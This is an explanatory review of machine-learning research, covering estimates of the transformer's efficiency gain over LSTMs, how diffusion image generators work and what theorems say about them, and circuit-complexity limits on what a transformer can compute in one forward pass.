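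The paper's headline figures have also changed between versions. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, about twice the latest one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a gain of 91 at 2017 compute in its August 2026 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, while the latest version of the paper gives 77. The finding that the gain grows with scale has not changed, and it deserves more trust than any of the totals.

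The experiment may overstate the transformer's advantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Other features of the experiment understate the advantage. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, and direct connections between distant positions are most useful in long texts. The compute-equivalent gain also counts operations rather than time. An LSTM that needs 29 times as many operations has to do many of them one after another, so its disadvantage in training time is even larger.

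### Seven times or sixty?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, 103 of them transformers. They fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of data, or a model of a given size, becomes more effective each year as methods improve. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

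To isolate the transformer's effect, they added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage, with a best fit of 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 45.7).

Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a different number, a 60-fold gain from LSTM to transformer. They probably took it from a sentence in which Ho and colleagues quote an older estimate of 61 as an illustration, just before presenting their own. The older estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014 that took 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. The base transformer reached the same quality about a fifth of the way through a training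 run of 3.3 × 10^18 operations, so it needed a 61st of the compute. Compared with GNMT, which was only a year older than the transformer, it needed a ninth of the compute.

So the estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 7, and the figure of 60 describes three years of progress in translation. With this correction, the two papers disagree about large models rather than small ones. The result of Gundlach and colleagues for small models, 7.9, is very close to 7.2, although they present it as far below the earlier estimate. In the statistical estimate, the gain hardly depends on scale, at 6.6 for 10^22 FLOPs and 7.2 for 10^25, while in the extrapolation from experiments it reaches the hundreds.

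The experiments are better evidence on this point, despite their size. The statistical estimate couldn't have found a steeper curve, because its model lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their overall model in which the exponents changed over time. These fitted the data about as well as the version they chose, which suggests that published results can't settle the question. The broader estimates are uncertain too. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Their model also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine, and calls the objection potentially devastating.

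### How much of the idea was new?

Attention predates the transformer by about three years. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent translation system so that the system could access every word of the original sentence while it wrote the translation. Seq2Seq instead compressed the whole sentence into its final hidden state and translated from that.

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) measured how much attention improved LSTMs on the English–German test that Vaswani and colleagues used two years later. The system scored 14.0 BLEU without attention. It scored 19.0, a gain of 5.0 points, with the best form of attention and with attention's results fed back into the next step. The big transformer beat the best earlier single system by 2.4 points. A point near 15 may not be worth the same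 as a point near 27, but on this test adding attention to LSTMs raised the score more than removing the LSTM did.

Luong and colleagues had already tried the dot product followed by softmax as one of their scoring methods. Other researchers had used self-attention, in which each position in a text uses information from the others. Vaswani and colleagues cite this work, and claim only that theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another by self-attention alone. They added the scaling factor and the multiple heads, among other things. Their bold step was to remove the recurrent part, which had seemed necessary until then.

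The earlier history also helps explain why estimates of the gain differ so much. The transformer's saving was 61 times over Seq2Seq, which had no attention, and 9 times over GNMT, which was recurrent but had attention. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained have no attention either, so their gain of 77 times at 2017 compute is also measured against a design that translation researchers had already improved on. Other methods improved between 2014 and 2016 as well, so the difference between 61 and 9 doesn't isolate attention's contribution. But it suggests that much of the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM comes from attention in general, and that the final step in 2017 brought roughly a tenfold gain at the time.

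### The gain needed scale

Training budgets rose enormously after 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while better methods brought a 22,000-fold gain. In their analysis, larger models and more data explain 89% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to GPT-3. Epoch AI equates the transformer's contribution to almost two years of progress in algorithms.

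Such figures treat architecture and scale as separate contributions. If the transformer's curve is steeper, they can't be separated, because the extra compute would have improved an LSTM much less, and the transformer would have saved much less compute at a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low if the transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

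A steeper scaling curve can also make one invention look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a transformer that beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018, and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Even if developers only spent more on compute in those seven years, a researcher using the LSTM as the baseline would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar case for a series of transformers that differ only in compute. The series seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

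Forethought used an earlier version of the same results to estimate how much of the measured progress depends on growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms appear to improve 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOPs. Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The transformer is therefore a weak precedent for a sudden leap in quality. In its first year it improved scores by two BLEU points and greatly lowered costs, and most of its value came later, as developers trained ever larger versions. It is better evidence that a change in architecture can keep improving results for years. Forethought adds that growing compute would eventually have made the idea hard to overlook, because at today's scale even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. On that view, Vaswani and colleagues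 made a discovery that others would soon have made without them.

Forethought also questions whether the transformer was such an exception. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights, with a constant twofold gain. Two other studies that Forethought cites found that the gain grows with scale, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other. If either study is right, mixture-of-experts shares the growth with scale that made the original transformer so valuable.

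### Better data

Another explanation for recent progress is that developers now train on much better text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Their architectures are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes much synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. To test the claim, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

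*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with the combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOPs of training compute, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest text, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest recipe.

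The oldest recipe in the experiment was GPT-2, already a transformer, so the result doesn't reduce the credit due to the 2017 architecture. It concerns later progress and agrees with other evidence about it. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four popular refinements of the transformer one at a time, the separate losses in efficiency multiplied to a factor of about 3.6. When they undid all four together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.3. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. The data experiment shows a similar overlap. Its two gains multiply to a factor of about 44, but moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency by a factor of only about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying gains that were measured separately can therefore exaggerate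 total progress.

The split between gains from data and gains from design could be different in large models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a lot. Mediocre text does less harm to a large model, and heavy filtering leaves too little text to train it on. Many changes to the transformer were also meant to make very large training runs possible without instability or memory shortages, a benefit that small experiments don't test. The researchers warn against concluding that work on models mattered less.

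OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5 and more efficient use of the chips by 2.5. Both models are transformers, so the introduction of that architecture in 2017 explains none of the difference.

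These comparisons mostly concern pre-training and miss much of what has changed since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much from their additional training as they would from ten times more pre-training compute. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than a steeper scaling curve. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which includes the practice tasks that developers now build for reinforcement learning.

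## What drove progress in image generation, and what has been proved about its limits?

Between 2020 and 2026, image generators improved through a better training objective, a way to represent pictures that takes less computation, the transformer, and language models that generate images. Researchers have proved that the diffusion procedure works if its network predicts noise accurately, and that under certain assumptions extra denoising steps add almost nothing to what the model can compute. Neither result explains the mistakes people notice most, such as hands with six fingers.

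### Adding noise and removing it

Most diffusion models follow the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training software scales the pixel values of a picture to lie between −1 and 1 and mixes in noise:

noisy pixel = a × original pixel + b × noise

The noise is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a² + b² = 1. Over 1,000 steps, a falls and b rises until almost nothing of the picture is left:

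| Step | a (picture) | b (noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 207 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The software can use the formula to compute any step directly. Suppose the original pixel is 0.5 and the random noise is 1.0. At step 207 the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. The network receives the whole noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise in every pixel. If it predicts 0.9 for this pixel, the squared error is (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Training reduces the average of these errors over many pictures and steps.

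Any prediction of the noise implies a prediction of the picture, here (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575. But a generator can't remove all the noise at once, because many different pictures could lie under heavy noise, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which looks blurry. So the program goes back one step at a time. At step 207 it subtracts 0.7% of the predicted noise, enlarges the values very slightly and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.065. Then it runs the network again on the result. Starting from pure noise, the program produces a picture in 1,000 such rounds. Many later versions leave out the fresh noise and need far fewer rounds.

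To steer the process, developers train the network on captioned pictures and give it the caption together with the noisy picture. The network usually combines the two through attention, where positions in the picture supply the queries and the words supply the keys and values. Many programs also exaggerate the prompt's effect by running the network with and without the prompt and multiplying the difference between the two predictions. If the network predicts 0.8 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.9 without it, a multiplier of 5 gives 0.9 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.4. A higher multiplier makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied.

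### Several advances, not one leap

Diffusion models date from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel knew of no work before theirs that had used them to generate high-quality images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, their model reached an FID of 3.17 (lower is better). NCSN, a closely related system from 2019, had scored 25.32.

This result brought diffusion roughly level with a more mature method, the generative adversarial network. In that method, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One such system, StyleGAN2+ADA, had already scored 3.26. Much of diffusion's gain came from a small change, which was to drop the weights that probability theory gives for the training loss. Those weights heavily emphasize steps with very little noise, where the task is easy. The model scored 13.51 with them and 3.17 without them.

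The next advance reduced the computation that diffusion requires. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) described a method in which one network shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers, diffusion takes place on that grid, and another network turns the result back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known system of this type, a 512-by-512 colour picture shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the diffusion model handles 48 times fewer numbers at every step.

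Until then, the noise predictor was usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture in stages and enlarges it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced it with a transformer that treats patches of the compressed picture as tokens. The largest model had an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for latent diffusion. How the models scaled was probably more important than that score. Models that did more computation per forward pass consistently had a lower FID, so developers could improve pictures by using more compute, as they already could with text.

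More recent gains on this benchmark are hard to interpret. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) changed the compressed space again and reached a score of 1.13, better than the score of about 1.8 for real photographs. Its smallest model also beat a much larger earlier one, which is a more useful result because it shows that part of the gain was in efficiency.

In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into the language model itself. Before that, according to the newsletter Interconnects, GPT-4o rewrote the user's request in more detail and passed the text to DALL·E, a separate diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as embedded deep in GPT-4o's architecture, so that it can use everything the model has learned. OpenAI also says the generator is autoregressive, which means that it produces a picture piece by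 piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. GPT-4o scored 75% on placing objects in GenEval, against 10% for DALL·E 2, but nearly three years separate the two systems, so the gain can't be credited to the change of design alone.

Image generation adopted the transformer in stages. Ho, Jain and Abbeel already had an attention layer inside their U-Net, latent diffusion used attention to connect images with prompts, and Peebles and Xie then replaced the rest of the network with a transformer. By 2025 a language model was generating the images. The architecture published in 2017 kept improving image generation for years, though the field had no single breakthrough comparable to the original paper.

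### What companies disclose about the systems of 2026

The leading systems of 2026 combine image generation with language models that reason, but their makers say little about how these systems produce images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and work through a prompt before producing the final image. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, this includes planning the composition and the positions of objects. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that OpenAI's research lead, Boyuan Chen, said the team had rebuilt the architecture from scratch but declined to say whether it uses diffusion or an autoregressive method. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September, covers training data, safety tests and watermarks but doesn't describe the architecture.

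Google discloses about as much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes the image generator as based on Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model that handles text, images and sound. The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image likewise refers readers to Gemini 3 Flash.

The two methods can also work together, with a language model producing a plan or a rough version and a diffusion model filling in the pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, suggested that GPT-4o may work this way. Theorems about diffusion may therefore apply to only one component of a current system, or to none.

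### Sampling works if the noise predictor does

*Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proved the main positive result about diffusion. The score of a noisy picture is the direction in which a small change would increase the picture's probability fastest. It equals minus the predicted noise divided by b, so a network that predicts the noise has also learned the score.

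The theorem assumes that the score changes smoothly (at a rate of at most L), that the pixel values have a finite average square, and that the network's average squared error is small enough. A further technical condition compares the pictures with pure noise. The program then produces pictures whose distribution is within ε of the real one after roughly

L²d/ε² steps

where d is the number of values in a picture. Twice as many values require twice as many steps, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

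The distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If ε is 0.05 and 1% of the real pictures show a hand with six fingers, at most 6% of the generated pictures can show one. If a generator draws six fingers much more often than this, the cause must be an inaccurate noise predictor or too few steps, rather than the procedure itself.

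The result was surprising because sampling from a distribution with many separate peaks is usually intractable. Pictures have such a distribution, since there are many plausible pictures of cats and of churches but hardly any in between. Earlier proofs either excluded such distributions or needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the picture. Real pictures may not satisfy the smoothness condition, because they probably fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. For that case, Chen and colleagues proved a version that uses a weaker measure of distance and requires only that pixel values have an upper and a lower bound.

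For a 1,024-by-1,024 colour picture, with L set to 1 and ε to 0.1, the formula gives about 315 million steps. Working systems use from one to a few hundred, so the formula isn't a practical guide to the number of steps.

The larger gap is that Chen and colleagues assume an accurate noise predictor and don't prove that training will find one. They consider such a proof out of reach for now, because nobody understands well enough how neural networks train. Later theorems make the same assumption, according to the survey *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024). The assumption also can't hold for every distribution. Computer scientists have good evidence that some mixtures of bell curves are infeasible to learn, and Chen and colleagues show that predicting the noise must then be infeasible for them too. The success of real generators suggests that photographs have some structure that makes the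 task easier, but no theorem establishes this.

### Why a perfect predictor would only copy

In that theorem, "accurate" means accurate on all pictures of the relevant kind, including those the network has never seen. Training measures accuracy only on the training set, and a network that perfectly predicted the noise in those pictures would be useless as a creative tool.

In a one-pixel example, the training set has two pictures, black (−1) and white (+1). At step 207, the network receives a noisy pixel of 0.2, which could be a white pixel with noise of −1 or a black one with noise of about 1.67. Smaller noise is more likely, and under the bell curve the probability of white is 71%. The perfect prediction is therefore 71% white and 29% black, which moves the pixel towards white. By a later round with less noise, say b = 0.3, the pixel has reached 0.4 and the probability of white is over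 99.9%. Each move towards white makes white more probable, so the pixel ends up exactly white.

The same thing happens with millions of pixels and millions of pictures. The perfect predictor compares the whole noisy picture with every picture in the training set, the probabilities concentrate on one of them, and the program reproduces it. Researchers have found real diffusion models copying training pictures in this way, but most of their output is new. The models must produce new pictures because the network doesn't completely minimise its training error.

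Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, identified the two failures that matter in convolutional networks. The network predicts the noise in each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best noise predictor with these two restrictions. It uses the same kind of weighted average as the perfect predictor but compares patches rather than whole pictures, so a patch near the top left can match one from the bottom right of a different training picture. (A refinement accounts for the picture's edges, which provide information about the positions of nearby pixels.) The finished picture is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

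In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and each patch is three pixels by three. A perfect predictor could reproduce only those two pictures. The restricted predictor can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Kamb and Ganguli then trained small convolutional networks on digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces, and gave the networks and the formula the same starting noise. According to their abstract, the formula explained a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in pixel values for the best network on each collection. The main text gives slightly lower figures, between 89% and 96%. The formula involves no training, although Kamb and Ganguli set its patch size at each stage by measuring the trained networks.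 Theories rarely predict a neural network's individual outputs this closely.

The match is weaker for a network that also has attention, where the formula explained a median of 77%, compared with 48% for the perfect predictor. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula produced only a jumble that resembled it. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, which the theory doesn't cover. The tests also used pictures at most 32 pixels wide and no text prompts. Commercial generators use attention, larger pictures and text prompts, so the theory describes simple diffusion models well but is only a starting point for larger ones.

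The memorisation result sets no upper limit on quality. It shows that developers shouldn't fully minimise the training error on a fixed set of pictures, which they can avoid by using more pictures, choosing a suitable architecture or stopping training earlier.

### Do more denoising steps add computing power?

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give a proof that does concern a limit. They call a problem inherently serial if it needs more successive steps as it grows and extra processors can't replace those steps. Many easy Sudoku puzzles can be solved at the same time, but in a hard one each entry depends on the others.

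A single forward pass of a transformer has a fixed number of stages, which keeps it within the class TC0 and out of reach of such problems. A diffusion model runs its network hundreds of times in a row, so it might seem to escape. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't:

1. They start from a later version of the sampling theorem, in which the error is at most c·(d(log T)³/T + e√(log T)). Here T is the number of steps, e is the error of the noise predictor and c is a constant. The d in this version is the intrinsic dimension of the possible answers, roughly the number of independent ways in which they can vary.
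2. If d stays fixed as the problem grows and e is small enough, some fixed T makes the correct answer more likely than not, even on very large problems.
3. A fixed number of passes, each with a fixed number of stages, still has a fixed number of stages in total.
4. Running many copies in parallel with different random noise and taking a majority vote removes the remaining errors. For each input length, some particular choice of noise works on every input. Finding it could take exponentially long, but the proof only needs it to exist.

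Even with unlimited steps, such a model can therefore solve only problems in TC0 (strictly, in a slightly larger version of the class, because of the last step).

If a puzzle has only one right answer, the noise in a noisy version of that answer is what remains after subtracting the answer. A network can therefore predict the noise accurately only if it has already computed the answer. It has to do this hard part within one forward pass, and the later passes only clean up the picture.

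The theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. It doesn't apply if the dimension of the answer grows with the problem, as it might if the model also drew its intermediate steps. It also doesn't apply to a network that predicts noise badly, and a network trained for some other purpose could in principle carry out any computation over repeated passes. The claim that inherently serial problems exist rests on a widely held but unproved belief in complexity theory. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a model might still solve most of the puzzles people give it, or get close enough.

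Liu and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite other researchers' experiments that fit the theorem. In one, picture quality stopped improving after about 300 steps. With additional training, some generators need only one to four steps and lose little quality. If the later steps did essential reasoning, removing them should lower quality more.

The limit hardly matters for most pictures, since a portrait or a landscape doesn't require a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before. It could matter for a picture of a solved maze, or for video. If a ball rolls behind a wall and the model hasn't kept track of it, the model may have to calculate every collision since the ball was last visible to work out where it reappears. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why generated videos often violate physics.

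The theorem also doesn't cover systems that reason in text before they draw, because the written steps add serial computation. A model can even write its reasoning in the image itself. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on questions about biology and cybersecurity, it told the model to draw an image containing both its reasoning and a final answer. The company didn't report whether the visible reasoning helped.

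### Miscounting

The theorem about serial computation can't explain why generators miscount. Counting doesn't require a long chain of steps, and TC0 circuits do it easily because their majority-vote gates already compare numbers. The sampling theorem doesn't explain miscounting either. It implies only that, if the program takes enough steps, the errors come from the noise predictor.

Kamb and Ganguli come closest to an explanation. Their networks sometimes drew trousers with too many or too few legs, or tops with the wrong number of sleeves, and the formula made the same mistakes from the same starting noise. In the last stages of denoising, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so one region can start to form a leg without information about how many legs the rest of the picture already has. This explains how one type of network goes wrong, but it doesn't imply that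 every generator must. It also covers only the parts of a single object, because the networks took no prompts and so couldn't be asked for three apples.

If this account is right, wider connections across the picture should help. Consistent with that, GPT-4o drew the requested number of objects on GenEval far more often than DALL·E 2. Generators have also become better at drawing relations between objects. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* tried a prompt that included a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of what earlier generators tended to draw. Images 2.0 handled it well with and without its thinking mode. This was a single prompt, but it suggests that the improvement doesn't depend entirely on written reasoning.

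Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this progress came from attention, better captions, larger models or moving image generation into language models, because the commercial systems changed in all these ways at once. A fair test would be to train generators that differ in only one of these ways on the same pictures, then compare how often each draws the requested number of apples.

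## What can a transformer not compute in one pass, and do written-out steps remove the limit?

A forward pass has a fixed number of successive stages, so a transformer that answers immediately almost certainly can't solve some problems that need more successive steps as they get larger, such as following a long chain of connections through a network. This isn't certain because most results of this kind depend on conjectures that nobody had proved by December 2026. Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit in theory, provided the model can write enough of them. Researchers have also proved some limits without relying on conjectures, but these hardly matter at the sizes of real models.

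### Layers as stages of a circuit

GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each forward pass goes through them once, whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand. A longer prompt only adds parallel work within each layer.

Theorists compare one pass of a transformer with a circuit, a network without loops made of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. AC0 is the smaller class of problems that such circuits can solve without majority gates.

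TC0 includes parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Take the string 10110. With a few constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1. Five such tests, for k from 1 to 5, run in parallel and give 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. One more gate can check the alternating sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0, which equals 1 because the number of 1s is odd. A million bits would need a million tests, but still only two main stages.

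The standard proof that a forward pass stays within TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. The step that requires majority gates is attention's averaging over many positions. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a network with a fixed number of layers does too.

The result depends on how many bits the network uses for each number. If that number is fixed, at 16 for example, the transformer is in AC0. Over a long enough text it can't attend equally to every token, because the weights become too small to represent. Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length n, which is enough to count positions (a million tokens take 20 bits). A transformer with softmax attention, the kind real models use, is then in TC0. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved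 that it remains in TC0 even if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of n.

### What lies outside TC0?

Suppose someone lines up some cups, calls out a list of swaps, and asks where each cup ends up. With four cups, the problem is in TC0 however long the list is. With five, a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s shows that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0. A single pass can therefore handle five-cup lists of every length only if TC0 and NC1 turn out to be the same class. The same holds for working out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true.

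Other problems belong to even larger classes. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with log n. NL also allows the computer to guess. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of n.

| Problem | A single pass fails on some long inputs if | Status in December 2026 |
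|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with a fixed number of bits per number | (no condition) | Proved |
| Tracking five cups, evaluating a formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open |
| Finding out whether a route exists on two-way streets | TC0 ≠ L | Open |
| The same with one-way streets | TC0 ≠ NL | Open |
| Computing the output of any given circuit | TC0 ≠ P | Open |
| Finding the winner from any position in Hex, on boards of any size | (no condition) | Proved |

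The two unconditional results are less useful than they look. The one about majority votes holds only because 16 bits are too few for extremely long inputs, and trained transformers do well on this task at ordinary lengths. The one about the board game Hex relies on an observation in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) that a computer can carry out a forward pass with logarithmic memory if it recomputes intermediate values as needed. Textbook theorems show that Hex needs more memory. But nobody knows a fast method for Hex on any kind of computer, so the result is little evidence of a weakness specific to transformers.

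In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. NC1, L and NL all lie between the two, so the other separations in the table were open as well. Several famous results in complexity theory followed that autumn, but none proved any of these separations. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, OpenAI's October 2026 release contained a proof that L equals BPL, which means that coin flips add nothing to what a computer with logarithmic memory can compute. In November, William Hoza proved that NL equals UL, a version of NL in which at most one sequence of guesses may succeed. Both results show that two classes are equal, but neither compares those classes with TC0.

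The closest result to a separation of the traditional complexity classes was VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. It shows that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and earlier posts on the same page that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so he sees no technique in the proof for separating the traditional classes.

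Aaronson reports that AI models refuted several hardness assumptions in October 2026, including two that were about half a century old, so it's harder than it was a year ago to say how much weight a widely believed conjecture deserves. But those assumptions concerned exact running times, and the new algorithms beat them by small margins. TC0 = P would be a much bigger surprise, because it would mean that any efficient calculation, however sequential it looks, could run in a fixed number of parallel stages.

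Even if all the conjectures are true, the limit applies only to inputs of unlimited length. In the cup problem, a network can merge neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging, and 256,000 take 18. If each round used two layers, 36 layers would be enough for the longer list, and GPT-3 has 96. So the TC0 limit wouldn't explain why a real model loses track of the cups after 50 swaps.

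### Who is the father of John's mother?

Peng and colleagues also proved a limit that needs no conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mother and the father of each of n people, then asks for John's maternal grandfather. This takes two lookups, one for John's mother and one for her father. A single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each.

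The proof imagines three people who share the information:

1. Faye knows everyone's father and Grace knows everyone's mother. Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace know the question too and can send Xavier messages, but they can't talk to each other.
2. Grace only has to send the name of John's mother, say Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so her message has to let Xavier look up anyone's father.
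3. The proof ignores biology and lets any of the n people be anyone's father, so there are n^n possible lists, and a complete list takes n log₂ n bits. With four people there are 256 lists, which take 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages for 256 lists, and at least two lists must share a message. Those lists disagree about somebody's father. If that somebody is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.
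4. An attention layer puts Faye in the same position. Its output is a weighted average, which is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights. The facts about fathers contribute d numbers to the upper sum and one to the lower, for each head. The weights depend on the question and on each fact separately, so they can't take account of who John's mother is. Everything about fathers therefore has to fit into H(d + 1) numbers of p bits.

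If a layer could answer reliably with fewer than n log₂ n bits, Faye could copy its calculation and do the impossible.

Peng and colleagues point out that their proof hardly depends on the question being about mothers. A single layer would have the same problem if a long list of birthplaces ended with "where was Einstein born?" and the answer had to appear at the position of the final token. The layer would first have to bring Einstein's name to that position before it could look up his birthplace.

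GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and each head outputs 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side of the formula is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right side exceeds this at about 14,350 people. A prompt about that many people would contain 28,700 sentences, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, so the theorem doesn't restrict even one of its layers in practice. Peng and colleagues say the limit applies when the number of items exceeds the layer's dimensions, which are typically in the hundreds. This makes the threshold sound much lower than it is, because the formula multiplies the dimensions together.

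The theorem also guarantees only a modest error rate. With 20,000 people and a layer the size of one of GPT-3's, it implies at least 10% wrong answers, averaged over all possible lists and questions. The bound never rises above a third, however long the list becomes.

### More layers

With a second layer, a transformer can solve the problem about John. The first layer finds his mother and adds her name to the representation of the question, and the second looks up her father. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper networks, which their proof didn't cover, had a similar weakness with longer chains.

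Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, supplied the first unconditional limit for transformers with several layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, listed in an awkward order. The table needed last comes first in the prompt, and in a language model each token can see only earlier tokens, so the tokens in that table know nothing about the results they will have to be combined with. A transformer with L layers fails at this task if

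Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can do it, so one extra layer makes an enormous difference.

The proof depends on the ban on looking ahead. An encoder, a transformer in which every position can see the whole text, can do the same task with about log L layers. Chen and colleagues explain that proving comparable limits for encoders would require breakthroughs in circuit theory. Their proof avoids this obstacle by using the restriction on decoders.

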